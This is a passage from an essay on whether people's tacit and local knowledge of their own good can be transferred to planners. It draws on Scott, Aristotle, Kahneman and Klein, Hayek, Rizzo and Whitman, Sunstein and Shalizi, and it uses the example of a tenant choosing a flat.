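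Language models can now do some of this observing. In *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves* (2026), Cho, Funk and colleagues used records of online maths lessons for young children. Earlier researchers had interviewed four expert tutors and turned their answers into a three-step guide to handling pupils' mistakes. Cho and colleagues had GPT-4o write another guide from 320 conversations that included experts' replies to such mistakes. They then asked 456 people with no experience of tutoring maths to reply to mistakes, and gave most of them a guide. On a ten-point scale, novices without a guide scored 0.84 points below the experts, those with the tutors' guide scored 0.43 below, and those with GPT-4o's guide scored about the same as the experts.

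GPT-4o also graded the replies. It rated those based on the model's guide as clearly more caring than those based on the tutors' guide, but found no reliable difference in usefulness. The model's guide added fairly ordinary advice to acknowledge the pupil's effort and finish with encouragement. The tutors' guide mentioned encouragement only as one option among many. An observer can evidently describe good practice better than the practitioners did. But the tutors could surely have given this advice themselves, so it seems more likely that they omitted it because other things stood out to them than because they couldn't put it into words.

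Only knowledge that no one can put into words would directly support the transfer claim, because no questionnaire, interview or observer's report could convey it to a planner who works from statements. The usual examples do not show that such knowledge exists. A cyclist may be unable to explain how she balances, but someone else might be able to. Collective knowledge is the best candidate for knowledge that no one can state.

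### Learning from examples

A machine may acquire knowledge that nobody can state. The expert systems of the 1970s and 1980s depended on written rules, and critics such as Hubert Dreyfus and Collins argued that much human know-how could not be put into rules. A system that learns from examples does not need written rules. Its developers show it a case, such as a photograph, and it produces an answer. A training procedure compares that answer with the correct one and slightly adjusts the system's internal numbers to reduce the error. After many repetitions, the developers test the system on cases it has not seen. Phones use systems trained this way to recognize their owners' faces, although people still cannot say how they recognize one another.

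Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, measured how much such a system can learn beyond what anyone manages to state. They collected 2.8 million texts, from short stories to software patches, along with the verdicts of readers, editors or reviewers. One model judged the texts using checks that a program could run and written criteria that a language model could apply. Another also learned directly from the texts and verdicts. For stories on a Reddit forum, the first model, using 144 criteria, ranked a popular story above an unpopular one 66.5 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. The trend suggested that adding more criteria would raise this only to 66.8 per cent. The second model reached 79 per cent, or about 73 after the researchers corrected for irrelevant clues.

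Spangher and colleagues don't go as far as calling this gap tacit knowledge, but they tested the obvious alternative explanations, such as badly worded criteria and weak judges, and none accounted for it. The gap also tended to be wider where more people took part in a verdict, as one would expect if it reflects Collins's collective tacit knowledge.

The success of trained systems shows that knowledge can be within a machine's reach even when nobody can state the rules. Philosophers still disagree about whether the machine then has the knowledge. According to *Where Polanyi Meets Galois* (2026), Budding argues that language models can acquire tacit knowledge in one technical sense. Collins and Thorne answer that scientists judge which papers to take seriously using knowledge formed in conversation within small, closed groups, which the models cannot currently reach. Yet in Spangher and colleagues'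 data, academic peer review was one of the fields where training on verdicts helped most. A model that predicts a field's verdicts may still be unable to take part in its discussions, but a planner may need only the predictions.

Such training does need examples that someone has marked right or wrong. Readers' votes mark the stories, and the votes can hardly be mistaken, because the aim is to predict them. Ana's past refusals have no such mark, because nobody saw how she would have fared in the flats she turned down. There are also very few of them, while the researchers had 317 million judgements. Their method treats a purely personal preference as noise. A model of Ana would have to use data from other tenants, which helps only as far as she resembles them.

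### Telling knowledge from confidence

People who claim tacit knowledge also need a way to measure success. If Ana has tacit knowledge, her judgements about flats should be right more often than chance. If she also knows better than the officer, her judgements should be right more often than his are when he has the file. Her confidence and her ability to explain her judgements do not count. The subjects who expected the shock at the right syllables had tacit knowledge even though their explanations were wrong.

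One tenant moves too seldom for such a test, but a group could take it. Suppose that ninety tenants are about to move to flats that the officer expects to suit them, and that each records beforehand whether she feels uneasy. These are invented results a year later:

| Feeling before the move | Tenants | Moves that turned out well |
|---|---|---|
| Uneasy | 30 | 18 |
| Not uneasy | 60 | 54 |
| All | 90 | 72 |

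The officer predicted 72 moves correctly. The tenants' feelings were correct for 66, counting the 54 good moves they felt easy about and the 12 bad ones they felt uneasy about. Predicting bad moves for thirty tenants picked at random, and good moves for the rest, would have been correct for 54 on average. The feelings therefore contain some knowledge, as the tacitness claim requires, but the access claim also requires the tenants to judge better than the officer, and they did not. The officer could still learn from them, because 40 per cent of the uneasy tenants' moves went badly, compared with 10 per cent of the others'. He could get this information by adding one question to his form, without anyone explaining what the unease was about.

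A record of success does not prove that a person knows how to do something. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy repeats an example from Katherine Hawley about Susie, who smokes to annoy Joe. Joe does not mind the smoke, but he hates the way she unconsciously taps the packet. Susie annoys him every time without knowing how to, and she would fail if a friend handed her a cigarette and she had no packet to tap. A tenant whose hunches have been right about flats in her own district may likewise be responding to something that flats in other districts lack, so a fair test of her hunches has to include unfamiliar places.

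The result also depends on who judges whether a move turned out well. If tenants rate their own moves, the uneasy ones may give low ratings partly because they expected to be unhappy. If the office goes by rent arrears and floor space, it will measure success by things already in its file, and the officer will seem to know more about his tenants than he does.

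## Mētis and practical wisdom as models of living well

A harbour pilot's skill is easier to judge than a tenant's hunch, because the ship either reaches its berth or does not. In chapter 9 of *Seeing Like a State* (1998), Scott uses the pilot to explain mētis, the practical skill people gain from experience of a particular setting. Even a captain who has crossed an ocean usually hands his freighter over to a local pilot when he approaches a major port. The pilot knows the tides, the shifting sandbars, the unmarked reefs and how the wind behaves off each headland. He brings the ship to its berth and, when it leaves, takes it back out to the sea lanes. Captains, harbourmasters and insurers all agree that his knowledge should prevail inside the harbour, though much of it would be useless in another port.

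Mētis is local, and people learn it by practice and use it to adjust quickly. The word is ancient Greek, and the Greeks often praised Odysseus for his mētis, which he used to repair his ship, hold his crew together and escape one trap after another. Scott thinks that books teach it badly, because it applies to situations that are broadly alike but never identical. Someone with mētis knows which rules of thumb to use and when to ignore them all.

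Some of Scott's own examples show that people can state knowledge that is hard to codify. While Scott was living in a Malaysian village, red ants were destroying the fruit of a mango tree. An old man called Mat Isa knew that small black ants were their enemies. He laid out dried palm fronds, which curl into tubes, and waited several weeks while the black ants' queens laid eggs in them. When the eggs began to hatch, he leaned the fronds against the tree. The black ants drove out the red ones and left the fruit alone. Scott learned this by asking, and he doubts that an agricultural official would have thought to ask. The story supports the access claim but gives little support to the tacitness claim, because Mat Isa could explain what he was doing.

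Scott chose his examples because they are successes, so they can't show how often local knowledge is right. He doesn't claim local knowledge always beats science. He thinks Mat Isa, for example, would have used a cheap pesticide if the local shop had sold one. By his figures, the old practice of inoculating people with smallpox matter killed 1 to 3 per cent of them, while Jenner's vaccination killed 0.1 per cent.

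Ana knows her street somewhat as a pilot knows a harbour. She knows when the stairs are busy, which shopkeeper gives credit and who will be at home on a Thursday. If she moves across the city, much of this knowledge becomes useless, and she has to start again as a novice. That is a real loss, and it is not in the housing officer's file. But a pilot has no special authority about a harbour he has never entered, and Ana likewise knows much less about what she would find after a move than about what she would lose.

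Scott adds that people with local knowledge usually care about a single outcome. A shipping insurer can work with the frequency of accidents, while a captain wants this voyage to end safely. Like the insurer, the housing office may be satisfied if 72 of its 90 moves turn out well, but Ana has only one move to think about.

The political philosopher Michael Oakeshott, on whom Scott draws, made a similar distinction between technical and practical knowledge. A cook can put technical knowledge into a recipe book, while practical knowledge is the ability to cook, and Oakeshott held that the written rules are "mere abridgements" of it. He also insisted that practical knowledge keeps changing, although people who want to replace it with a plan tend to think it is fixed. Scott agrees, but thinks Oakeshott overlooked how many people have good reason to despise the past they inherit through tradition.

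Oakeshott distinguishes two kinds of knowledge that go into doing something, such as cooking. A cook can have both without knowing whether cooking is a good way to spend her life. Mētis is limited in the same way. A harbor pilot's skill lies in getting the ship to its berth, a goal everyone involved already agrees on.

### Aristotle on practical wisdom

Practical wisdom is also supposed to cover the choice of what to aim for. In book VI of the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle describes the practically wise person as someone who deliberates well about what is good for himself, not only for his health or strength but for living well in general.

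Much of what Aristotle says about practical wisdom would also fit mētis. Practical wisdom, he says, has to grasp particulars as well as general truths. Someone who knows that light meat is wholesome, but not which meats are light, is less likely to make anyone healthy than someone who knows only that chicken is wholesome. Particulars become familiar through experience, which young people lack, so they can be excellent mathematicians but not practically wise. Aristotle advises his readers to heed what experienced and older people say, even when they offer no proof, because experience has "given them an eye".

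Mētis differs from practical wisdom mainly in that it can serve bad ends. It resembles what Aristotle calls cleverness, the ability to hit whatever target one has set oneself, which he thinks bad people can have. A landlord's agent who knows which tenants are frightened of losing their homes, and what to say to each of them, has a good deal of mētis and may use it to get them out. Practical wisdom requires the right ends, so Aristotle concludes that nobody can have it without being good. He also points out that a craftsman who makes a mistake on purpose is better at his craft than one who makes it by accident, whereas a person who knowingly acts badly is less wise than one who does so by mistake.

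Aristotle says at one point that virtue sets our ends and practical wisdom finds the means, which seems to imply that wisdom plays no part in determining ends. Swartwood, in *Wisdom as an Expert Skill* (2012), prefers a reading on which the wise also work out what a general end amounts to in a particular case. In his example, a woman learns that her dying brother's wife has been unfaithful. She wants to be kind, but she has to decide whether it is kinder to tell him or to keep quiet. Ana's situation is similar if she wants a secure home and has to decide whether security means low rent or neighbours she can rely on.

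Aristotle gives critics of planning less support than they might hope. He thinks Pericles and men like him can see what is good for people in general as well as for themselves, and that wisdom about one's own life and wisdom about a city are the same state of mind. On this view, a statesman could know a good deal about what makes Ana's life go well. He would still need to know the particulars of her life, but Aristotle does not say that only she could supply them.

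### The case for treating it as a skill

If practical wisdom is a skill, research on how people acquire skills should show what they can learn about living well. The philosopher Julia Annas revived the ancient comparison between virtue and skill, but Matt Stichter's *Ethical Expertise* (2007) reports that she thinks Aristotle rejected it. One of his reasons was that making something, such as a house, has an end beyond the making itself, while acting well is its own end.

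Swartwood defends the comparison by using firefighting as the example rather than a skill like carpentry. Living well and firefighting both require complicated choices in limited time, and those choices are difficult to carry out. Kahneman and Klein recount in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009) that officers commanding crews at fires usually thought of only one option, although the researchers studying them had expected them to weigh two. The officers recognized a pattern from earlier fires, imagined how the obvious response would go, and changed or dropped it if they foresaw trouble.

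Swartwood concludes from research of this kind that experts in such fields have five abilities. They often see at once what to do, can reason it out when intuition fails, can tell when to rely on intuition and when on reasoning, can manage their own fear or fatigue, and know how to get better. He argues that understanding how to conduct one's life almost certainly requires the same five, and that wisdom is therefore an expert skill. Ana uses several of them on an ordinary evening when she notices that she has done too much, remembers that she always feels more capable after coffee than she is, and makes herself go to bed.

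The argument also addresses part of Aristotle's worry about ends. A fire officer wants to save lives, protect the crew and limit the damage, and when these aims conflict he has to decide what fighting this fire well would mean. Swartwood admits that a skilled firefighter could use what he knows to start fires, whereas a wise person could not use wisdom for bad ends. He replies that wisdom covers all of a person's goals, while firefighting covers only a few. This seems fair, but it means that the research on firefighters explains how people pursue ends and make them specific, not how they come to have good ones.

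Annas and Stichter disagree about whether people with this skill can explain their decisions. Annas holds that the virtuous person grasps the general principles behind her decisions. Stichter objects that experts rely mostly on intuition and often cannot give their reasons. Swartwood thinks wisdom needs both intuition and reflection. If Annas is right, people who are wise about their own lives should be able to tell a planner a lot, and the claim that such knowledge is tacit would apply mainly to people who are less wise.

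A study described by Kahneman and Klein suggests that patient questioning may draw out knowledge that people cannot put into words unaided. Nurses in a neonatal intensive care unit could detect dangerous infections before blood tests came back positive, but at first they could not say how. Interviewers asked them about particular cases and identified a range of signs, including some that had not yet appeared in the medical literature. Nurses at another hospital confirmed the findings, which then went into a training programme. A planner might likewise learn more by asking people about particular days and decisions than by asking what is good for them.

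### The problem of feedback

The philosopher Daniel Jacobson argued in 2005 that wisdom about how to live is not a skill people could plausibly acquire. Practice improves a skill only if there is an uncontentious standard of success and the learner finds out whether she has met it. A chess player finds out by winning or losing. Someone deciding how to live has her own satisfaction or regret and other people's praise or blame to go by, but these reflect the standards that she and they already hold.

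Swartwood (2013), in *Cultivating Practical Wisdom*, rejects several easy answers to this problem. One is that people could make their judgements more consistent. He imagines James, who feels torn about giving money to beggars and over the years stops feeling sympathy for them. James's views are now more consistent, but they may well be worse. Swartwood's own answer is that people can also learn which ways of making decisions tend to go wrong. If someone realizes that she believed something only because she wanted it to be true, or because everyone around her expected her to, she has a reason to think again, whatever she decided.

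This helps, but less than Swartwood needs. If Ana realizes that her unease came from a dread of packing, she learns to distrust it but still doesn't know whether she would be happy across the city. To find out which methods of deciding are reliable, people also need to know how the decisions turned out, which brings back the question of what counts as turning out well.

Jacobson's objection is weaker for well-being than for wisdom about everything one ought to do. If well-being consists in pleasure, Ana has an agreed standard of success and gets evidence every day of whether she is meeting it. On an objective-list theory, she can still notice that she has no friends. The standard is most open to dispute when a choice changes what she values, as emigrating or having a child may do, because she can then judge the result by her old values or her new ones. For most other choices, the larger problem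 is that evidence comes too rarely and too late.

### Daily routines and large decisions

Kahneman and Klein give the clearest account of when experience produces reliable intuition. They expected to disagree, since Kahneman had spent much of his career demonstrating errors of intuitive judgement and Klein had mostly studied experts who get things right, but they largely agreed. They conclude that skilled intuition needs a regular environment, in which learnable signs predict what happens next, and long practice with quick, clear feedback. Larrick and Feiler, in *Expertise in Decision Making*, report a broad consensus that expertise in decisions appears only under specifiable conditions.

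The table below applies these conditions to five things a person might know about her own good. The entries are rough judgements about ordinary life.

| What she might know | Chances to practise | When she sees the result | What can mislead her |
|---|---|---|---|
| How much to do in a day | Every day | That evening or the next morning | A change in her health |
| How to keep a friendship going | Several a week | Often at once, from a face or a voice | Politeness |
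| Whom to marry | One or two | Over years | She cannot see the other marriages she might have had |
| Whether to emigrate | One or two | Over years | Both countries change, and so does she |
| Which career to enter | A handful | Within months for the daily work, decades for the rest | Luck and changes in the trade |

Knowledge of daily routines meets both conditions well. Ana's body is fairly regular, and if she overdoes it on Monday, she feels the effects on Tuesday. Friendship is less predictable, but she gets a lot of practice at it. Kahneman and Klein remark that anyone can recognize tension or fatigue in a familiar voice on the phone.

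An invented example shows why the number of trials matters. Suppose that Ana has moved house five times and that her feeling about the move was right four times. Coin tosses would do at least that well 6 times in 32, or about 19 per cent of the time, so this record gives her little reason to trust her feelings about moves, even if they are good. Suppose she had also guessed on two hundred mornings whether she could manage a long walk, and had been right on 140 of them. Coin tosses would do that well less than once in a million attempts. Her success rate is lower for walks than for moves, but it is much stronger evidence of skill because it rests on many more guesses.

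Even frequent feedback can mislead. Kahneman and Klein tell of a doctor early in the twentieth century who often sensed which patients were about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling their tongues, and because he did not wash his hands, he gave them the disease. Similarly, a man who expects his friends to tire of him may stop calling them, then take it as proof that he was right when they stop calling too.

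Professionals are often expert at some of their tasks and not at others, which Kahneman and Klein call fractionated expertise. This can make them overconfident, because they trust their judgement equally in both kinds of task. Psychotherapists, for example, may know a patient very well and get good feedback on their short-term judgements, but little on their long-term ones. Ana knows herself well in the same sense. She may be right to trust her feeling that she needs an hour alone after work, but wrong to trust her feeling about the next ten years as much. She can't tell which feeling is more reliable by how sure she is, because confidence depends more on whether the information fits together than on how good it is. Stichter (2023) suggests that wisdom may be the product of several related skills, and if so a person could be wise about her daily life but not about its long-term course.

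Outsiders may have an advantage where the available signs predict outcomes only weakly. Kahneman and Klein cite a review of 136 studies, mostly from clinical psychology and medicine, that compared experts' judgements with predictions made by formula. The formulas did better in 63 studies, the experts did better in 8, and there was no real difference in 65. Occupational choice was among the subjects where the formulas' advantage was largest. The formulas did better mainly because they used weak evidence consistently, and they were still often wrong. A formula needs a body of similar cases, stable conditions and a measurable outcome. An emigration office might have thousands of cases, but it would have to decide what counts as emigration going well. These results are a reason to doubt that people are the best judges of their largest decisions, but they do not show that a planner is better.

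People can sometimes turn a large decision into a series of small ones. Scott quotes a description of erosion control in a Japanese valley, where engineers build a dam or two and wait to see how the valley responds before deciding on the next. Ana could stay with a friend across the city for a month. Partners who live together before marrying learn how each other behaves when tired or short of money, and this everyday knowledge bears on the larger choice. Small steps work less well for emigration, where the first months may be unlike the rest, and hardly at all for having a child.

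### The wise adviser

If living well is a skill, some people will be better at it than others. Scott says mētis is "not democratically distributed", partly because it takes a knack and partly because guilds and other groups keep their knowledge to themselves. Swartwood thinks wise people are rare because becoming wise takes so much effort. The model may therefore favour a wise adviser over the ordinary person whose choices critics of planning use it to defend.

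Aristotle raises a version of this objection. People who want to be healthy obey a doctor without learning medicine, so perhaps they could obey the wise without becoming wise. He answers that practical wisdom is worth having for its own sake and makes a person happy by being part of happiness, as health makes her healthy. He adds that acting well requires choosing the act for its own sake. Someone who followed perfect instructions all her life would miss part of what makes a life good. This resembles Mill's view that choosing is part of living well. Both views give people a reason to develop their own judgement, but neither makes that judgement more accurate.

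A more practical difficulty is finding a wise adviser. Swartwood points out that a learner who cannot yet tell good decisions from bad ones cannot reliably tell who makes good ones. Reputation is also a poor guide in fields where people get little useful feedback. Kahneman and Klein cite Philip Tetlock's finding that experienced political experts forecast long-term events no better than untrained newspaper readers. An adviser on marriage or emigration has seen more cases than his client, but this helps only if he learns how they turned out. A housing officer who has moved four hundred families but hears again only from those who complain gets very little feedback. The case for deferring to the doctor who treats Ana's lungs is much stronger, because the doctor sees Ana again and can compare her scans.

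Less educated people sometimes have more practical skill than educated people. Scott argues that people who are barely getting by have a strong reason to observe carefully. In his example, a fisherman has more need to study the habits of fish when they are scarce than when they are plentiful. A tenant who has fed three children on irregular wages probably knows more about making money last until Friday than the officer who assesses her budget.

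Almost everyone has long practice at living her own life, so knowledge of the particulars of one's own life is spread much more evenly than wisdom about ends or large decisions. A good decision may need both. Aristotle says that a person can go wrong by not knowing that heavy water is bad, or by not knowing that the water in front of him is heavy. Similarly, an adviser may know the general truth while only Ana can check the particulars. Aristotle calls the ability to judge soundly what someone else says about a practical matter "understanding", and he says that it only judges, whereas practical wisdom also gives orders. An adviser with this ability would listen to Ana describe her street and perhaps notice that she values it more than she had realized. But that takes a long conversation, which an office with thirty thousand tenants can have with very few of them.

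## Whether Hayek's knowledge problem extends to people's ends

In *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, Hayek explains how millions of people in a market coordinate their plans without discussing them at length. If one person knew all the available resources and techniques and everybody's preferences, working out how best to use the resources would be a problem of pure logic. In practice, each person has only a few pieces of this knowledge, and these are often incomplete or conflict with other people's. Hayek's knowledge problem is how a society can make use of them all.

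Hayek concedes that experts may have the best command of scientific knowledge, but says they lack knowledge of "the particular circumstances of time and place". A shipper makes a living by filling steamers that would otherwise sail half empty, and an estate agent by knowing about temporary opportunities. An authority could collect statistics on ships and houses, but statisticians have to lump together things that differ in location and quality, and those differences may matter for a particular decision. He therefore wants planners to leave such decisions to the "man on the spot".

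The man on the spot knows little about the rest of the economy, but he can learn what he needs from prices. In Hayek's example, someone finds a new use for tin, or one source of supply disappears. The price rises, so people who use tin buy less of it. Some switch to substitutes, which then become more expensive too, and the effect spreads through the economy. Hardly anyone knows what happened, and it makes no difference to them whether demand rose or supply fell. The price reflects how scarce tin has become relative to other things, but not the cause, the place or the needs of whoever is now using more tin. Hayek counts this as an advantage, because people can respond correctly while knowing very little.

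Hayek's argument supports the transfer claim even if everybody can put what they know into words. The shipper, for example, could easily say which steamer has room. Hayek's reasons are that such facts are scattered, soon out of date and lost in statistics. Later writers nevertheless often read the essay as an argument about tacit knowledge, as Boettke, Candela and Truitt do in *The Socialist Calculation Debate* (2024).

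### From means to ends

Nearly everything in the essay concerns means, such as ships, machines and tin. Ends come up briefly, when Hayek says that people use resources "for ends whose relative importance only these individuals know". Someone who wants to extend his argument from tin to Ana's well-being needs four premises:

- People differ in how they rank their ends.
- Each person knows her own ranking better than outsiders do.
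- A planner cannot obtain that knowledge in a form he can use.
- If people decide for themselves, their decisions will make good use of it.

Whether the first premise holds depends on how finely one describes people's ends. Boettke and colleagues quote Samothrakis, who argued in 2021 that most people share the same top priorities, such as food, shelter and health, and that machine-learning models could therefore forecast what they will want. They reply that people want different things from their shelter. One household would give up floor space for a garden, and another would give up a dishwasher for more cupboards. Both sides are partly right, because a planner can safely assume that Ana wants a secure home, but he can't infer from this how much extra rent she would pay to stay near her neighbours.

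Hayek asserts the second premise without arguing for it. He hardly needs to for his purposes, because an economy has to respond to the trade-offs people actually make, wise or not. But applying the argument to well-being also requires that Ana's ranking be a good guide to what would make her life go well. She may be wrong about that, as people can be on nearly every theory of well-being.

The third premise is somewhat weaker because ends usually change more slowly than circumstances. Hayek's case against central planning relies heavily on change; he says economic problems arise only because of it. Boettke and colleagues add that people's tastes are fairly stable, and that demand changes mainly because the available goods and their prices change. If so, the housing office could ask Ana once about her attachment to her street and rely on the answer for years. It would still have to keep up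 with her neighbour's illness and Ana's new work shifts. It would also need to know how she would trade one end against another when a new flat came up, which it could not work out from a list of her ends.

### What no price records

The analogy with tin matters most for the fourth premise, and part of the analogy holds. Suppose that flats downwind of the brewery are cheap because many people dislike the smell of malt. Ana refuses one and pays more elsewhere, while someone who doesn't mind the smell takes it and saves money. Both have acted on what they know about themselves. Ana need not be able to say what was wrong with the flat, because her refusal has the same effect on rents whether or not she gives a reason. Markets therefore let people use tacit knowledge of their ends without reporting it.

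But the rent only shows Ana what other people would pay for the flat, not whether her life there would go well. A business does get feedback on its own aim. Boettke and colleagues explain that a profit shows a producer that she has moved resources to a more valuable use, and that continued losses eventually force her out of business. Ana could pay a low rent for ten years and be lonely throughout, and no account would record that as a loss. Prices help people act on their judgements about their own good, but do little to correct those judgements.

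What people will pay also depends on what they have. Suppose that Ana and another tenant both want a ground-floor flat, Ana because her lungs make stairs difficult and the other tenant because he has a bicycle. Ana has £1,200 a month and he has £6,000. Assume that well-being rises with the logarithm of income, so that losing a tenth of one's income is equally bad at any level. On that scale, the flat would add 0.10 to Ana's well-being and 0.03 to his. The most that each would pay in extra monthly rent is income × (1 − e^−benefit):

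Ana: 1,200 × (1 − e^−0.10) ≈ £114

The other tenant: 6,000 × (1 − e^−0.03) ≈ £177

He outbids her, although the flat would do her more than three times as much good. These figures are invented, but the problem is general. Shalizi (2012), in *In Soviet Union, Optimization Problem Solves You*, points out that markets respond only to demand backed by money, and argues that money must be distributed fairly equally for markets to signal what people need. A defender of Hayek can answer that prices are meant to coordinate plans, not measure well-being. That is a fair defence of prices, but it means that the case for letting Ana decide what is good for her has to rest on her own judgement much more than on prices.

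### What a paternalist would have to know

In *The Knowledge Problem of New Paternalism* (2009), the economists Mario Rizzo and Glen Whitman use Hayek's argument to oppose paternalism, where prices play no part. They distinguish old paternalists, who think drinking is bad whether or not the drinker enjoys it, from new paternalists, who want to help people do better by their own standards. New paternalists draw on behavioural economics, the study of systematic errors in choice, and favour measures such as taxes on fatty food and automatic enrolment in savings plans. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein, two leading advocates of this approach, judge people's choices against what those people would choose with complete information, unlimited cognitive abilities and no lack of willpower.

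Rizzo and Whitman grant the psychological findings for the sake of argument. They then list what a policymaker would have to know to improve people's lives by their own standards:

- what a person's true preferences are
- how large each of her biases is
- what she already does to correct them, and how the policy would affect this
- how her biases affect one another
- whether the policy would lead her to unlearn self-control
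- how much people differ in all these respects.

A man's impatience may make him save too little, while an exaggerated fear of poverty in old age makes him save more. If an official corrects only the fear, the man will save too little.

The earlier savings example, in which people save 6 points too little on average, shows how much some of this ignorance matters. Suppose impatience alone would leave people 10 points short, but they make up 4 points through habits such as moving money on payday. An official who measures impatience in a laboratory may introduce a subsidy that raises saving by 10 points, leaving people 4 points over. Another official correctly measures the shortfall of 6 and adds 6, but people then drop their habits and end up 4 points short. Each official makes one of the mistakes on the list, yet people end up off by 4 points on average instead of 6. Any net increase between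 0 and 12 points would bring average saving closer to what is best.

Rizzo and Whitman conclude that the obstacles together remove any presumption that the new paternalism improves welfare. That seems too strong, because an official who knows the direction and rough size of a common error can do some good without knowing much else. Their point about differences between people is harder to answer. If half the population saves 12 points too little and the other half saves the right amount, raising everyone's saving by 6 points leaves everyone 6 points off. The average squared error falls from 72 to 36, but the people who were saving the right amount now save too much.

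The arithmetic also depends on each person having a best level of saving, and therefore on the first item on the list. Suppose a woman plans on Monday to save Friday's wages, but on Friday wants to spend them. The new paternalists usually side with the Monday plan. Rizzo and Whitman cite Kivetz and Keinan's finding that people sometimes regret having been too farsighted, so the more patient preference isn't always the true one. When officials cannot tell which preference to serve, Rizzo and Whitman expect them to substitute their own.

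In *Knowledge Problems in Paternalist Policymaking* (2019), a chapter of their book *Escaping Paternalism*, Rizzo and Whitman list knowledge that policymakers lack and describe it as local and tacit. The description fits some items better than others. A person's payday habits are local, and her true preferences may be partly tacit. But she usually doesn't know how large her own biases are or how they interact, and a researcher might measure them better than she could. The list therefore supports the transfer claim more than the access claim.

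### Sunstein's replies

In *Hayekian behavioral economics*, Sunstein (2021) interprets Hayek as arguing for freedom of choice on the basis of what choosers know, and counters with evidence that choosers err. He proposes to reduce the knowledge problem by studying what people choose under good conditions. He would ask five questions, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Hayekian behavioral economics* (2020): what do people choose when they (1) are consistent and ignore irrelevant factors, (2) are informed, (3) choose actively, (4) are free of biases such as unrealistic optimism, and (5) attend to everything that matters? Sunstein thinks research can answer all five.

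Suppose the housing office applies Sunstein's method to tenants who have spent a month in each district before choosing, and 70 per cent of them take the larger flat across the city. The office could then offer that flat first to everyone, using what those tenants knew about themselves without asking for their reasons. The method therefore accepts a version of the access claim, limited to people who choose under good conditions, but challenges the transfer claim.

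The method works less well for Ana, who may belong to the other 30 per cent. A mistaken default does her little harm if she can turn the offer down, but it may harm her a great deal if the office forces her to move. Tenants willing to try both districts may also be unusually adaptable. Because a well-informed tenant can still be too optimistic, Sunstein's five questions may have different answers, and someone has to decide which one counts.

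In *The unsolved Hayekian knowledge problem in behavioral economics*, Rizzo and Whitman reply that the debate has to move from general statements to the details of policy. Sugden (2021), in *How Hayekian is Sunstein's behavioral economics?*, objects that Sunstein has only renamed the approach he developed with Thaler, and that Sunstein's knowledge problem is fundamentally different from Hayek's. The tin example supports Sugden, because Hayek wanted people to be able to use what they already know, and nobody has to correct the buyers of tin first, whereas Sunstein wants to find out what people would choose if they knew more and reasoned better. In *'Come on, man!' On errors, choice, and Hayekian behavioral economics*, Sunstein answers that saying what a dead thinker would think partly means putting the thinker's ideas in their best light. Sunstein's method could be useful whether or not Hayek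 would have liked it.

In *The Use of Algorithms in Society* (2023), Sunstein also argues that algorithms can correct human error by reducing both bias and noise, meaning inconsistency between judgements that ought to agree. His examples include judges deciding on bail, who are biased by the current offence and the defendant's mugshot, and doctors deciding whom to test for heart attacks, who are biased by the current symptoms. But the doctors already know they are looking for heart attacks, and whether a patient has had one is a matter of fact, so an algorithm that outperforms them has found better means to an agreed end. It would be much harder to train one to decide how much Ana's rent should count against her friendships, because no later test result would show whether its answer was right.

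### Buchanan's stronger thesis

Hayek, Rizzo and Whitman all assume that people have knowledge that a planner lacks. The economist James Buchanan questions whether the facts the planner is missing exist before people act. In *Order Defined in the Process of its Emergence* (1982), he complains that admirers of the market say its results look like the work of an all-knowing designer. He thinks this may concede the argument, because it suggests that a clever enough designer could have reached the same result without a market. In a passage reproduced in Liberty Fund's *James Buchanan on "process" and the market order*, he says that the market's allocation of goods "does not, and cannot, exist independently of the trading process".

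Applied to preferences, Buchanan's thesis is that people form their rankings by choosing, rather than starting with a complete ranking that their choices reveal. Before Ana visits the flat and decides, there may be no fact about whether she prefers it to her own, in which case even a planner who could read her mind would find no preference to collect. This view goes further than Anderson's idea that people discover by experiment which life suits them, because it implies that Ana partly creates her preference.

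The thesis very strongly supports the transfer claim but weakens the access claim. If Ana has no preference yet, she can't know it better than the officer does, so her right to decide cannot rest on such knowledge. It would have to rest on the preference being hers to form. That sounds more like Mill's remark that a person's own way of arranging his life is best because it is his own.

The thesis also can't be true of every preference. Ana repeatedly refused flats on streets without shops, which suggests that she had a settled disposition before she chose. The thesis is more plausible where the options are new to her or she finds them hard to compare. It also concerns what she prefers, which may differ from what is good for her. The damp was harming Ana's lungs before she had any view about it. Under hedonism, the pleasure she would get from each flat need not depend on her having ranked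 them. Only theories that tie well-being closely to desire or valuing would imply that, until she had a preference, there was no fact about which flat was better for her.

### Whether computing removes the problem

Hayek wrote his essay during a long dispute about socialism. Ludwig von Mises had argued in 1920 that without private ownership of the means of production, capital goods would have no real prices, so planners could not compare costs. Oskar Lange replied in the 1930s that a planning board could find suitable prices by trial and error, cutting them when stocks piled up and raising them when stocks ran low. By the 1960s, Lange thought a computer could find these prices. Conversable Economist's *Will AI Make a Planned Economy Feasible* (2023) quotes his prediction that it would solve the equations "in less than a second", and a more recent prediction from Jack Ma, the founder of Alibaba,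 that big data would finally make a planned economy possible.

Shalizi worked out how long the calculation might take. The Soviet economy of 1983 had about 12 million distinct products, and he generously assumed that a computer could solve a planning problem of that size in one second. But a winter coat in Smolensk is no use to someone in Moscow, so a plan has to treat the same product in different places as different goods. With only a thousand places, there are 12 billion quantities to set. For a linear problem with n quantities and m constraints, solved to within an error of ε, the best guarantee Shalizi had in 2012 was a number of steps proportional to

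(m + n)^(3/2) × n² × log(1/ε)

If the number of constraints grows along with the number of quantities, the time grows roughly as n^3.5. A problem a thousand times larger then takes about 30 billion times as long, or about a thousand years instead of one second. Accepting a less precise answer saves little time, because the time depends only logarithmically on ε.

This obstacle depends on the methods and machines available. With a method whose running time grew only in proportion to the problem's size, the same plan would take about seventeen minutes. Shalizi's other difficulty would remain, because planners have to say what they want to maximize before anyone can calculate the best plan. They have to decide, for example, how many towels they would give up for another nappy. Leonid Kantorovich, the Soviet mathematician who pioneered this kind of planning, avoided the question by assuming fixed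 proportions of goods, but somebody still had to choose them. Citizens could vote on summaries of rival plans, but officials would then have to fill in the details, and Shalizi points out that this takes as many value judgements as writing the summaries did.

The housing office faces the same difficulty on a smaller scale. Suppose it wants to match 30,000 tenants to 30,000 flats as well as possible. A standard method takes roughly 30,000³, or 27 trillion, steps, which a computer performing ten billion steps a second would finish in 45 minutes. But first the office needs 900 million numbers, one for how good each flat would be for each tenant. If Ana rated one flat a minute for eight hours a day, she would need more than twelve working weeks to rate them all. Her ratings would be guesses about flats she had never lived in, and the office would still have to decide whether her seven out of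 ten meant the same as her neighbour's.

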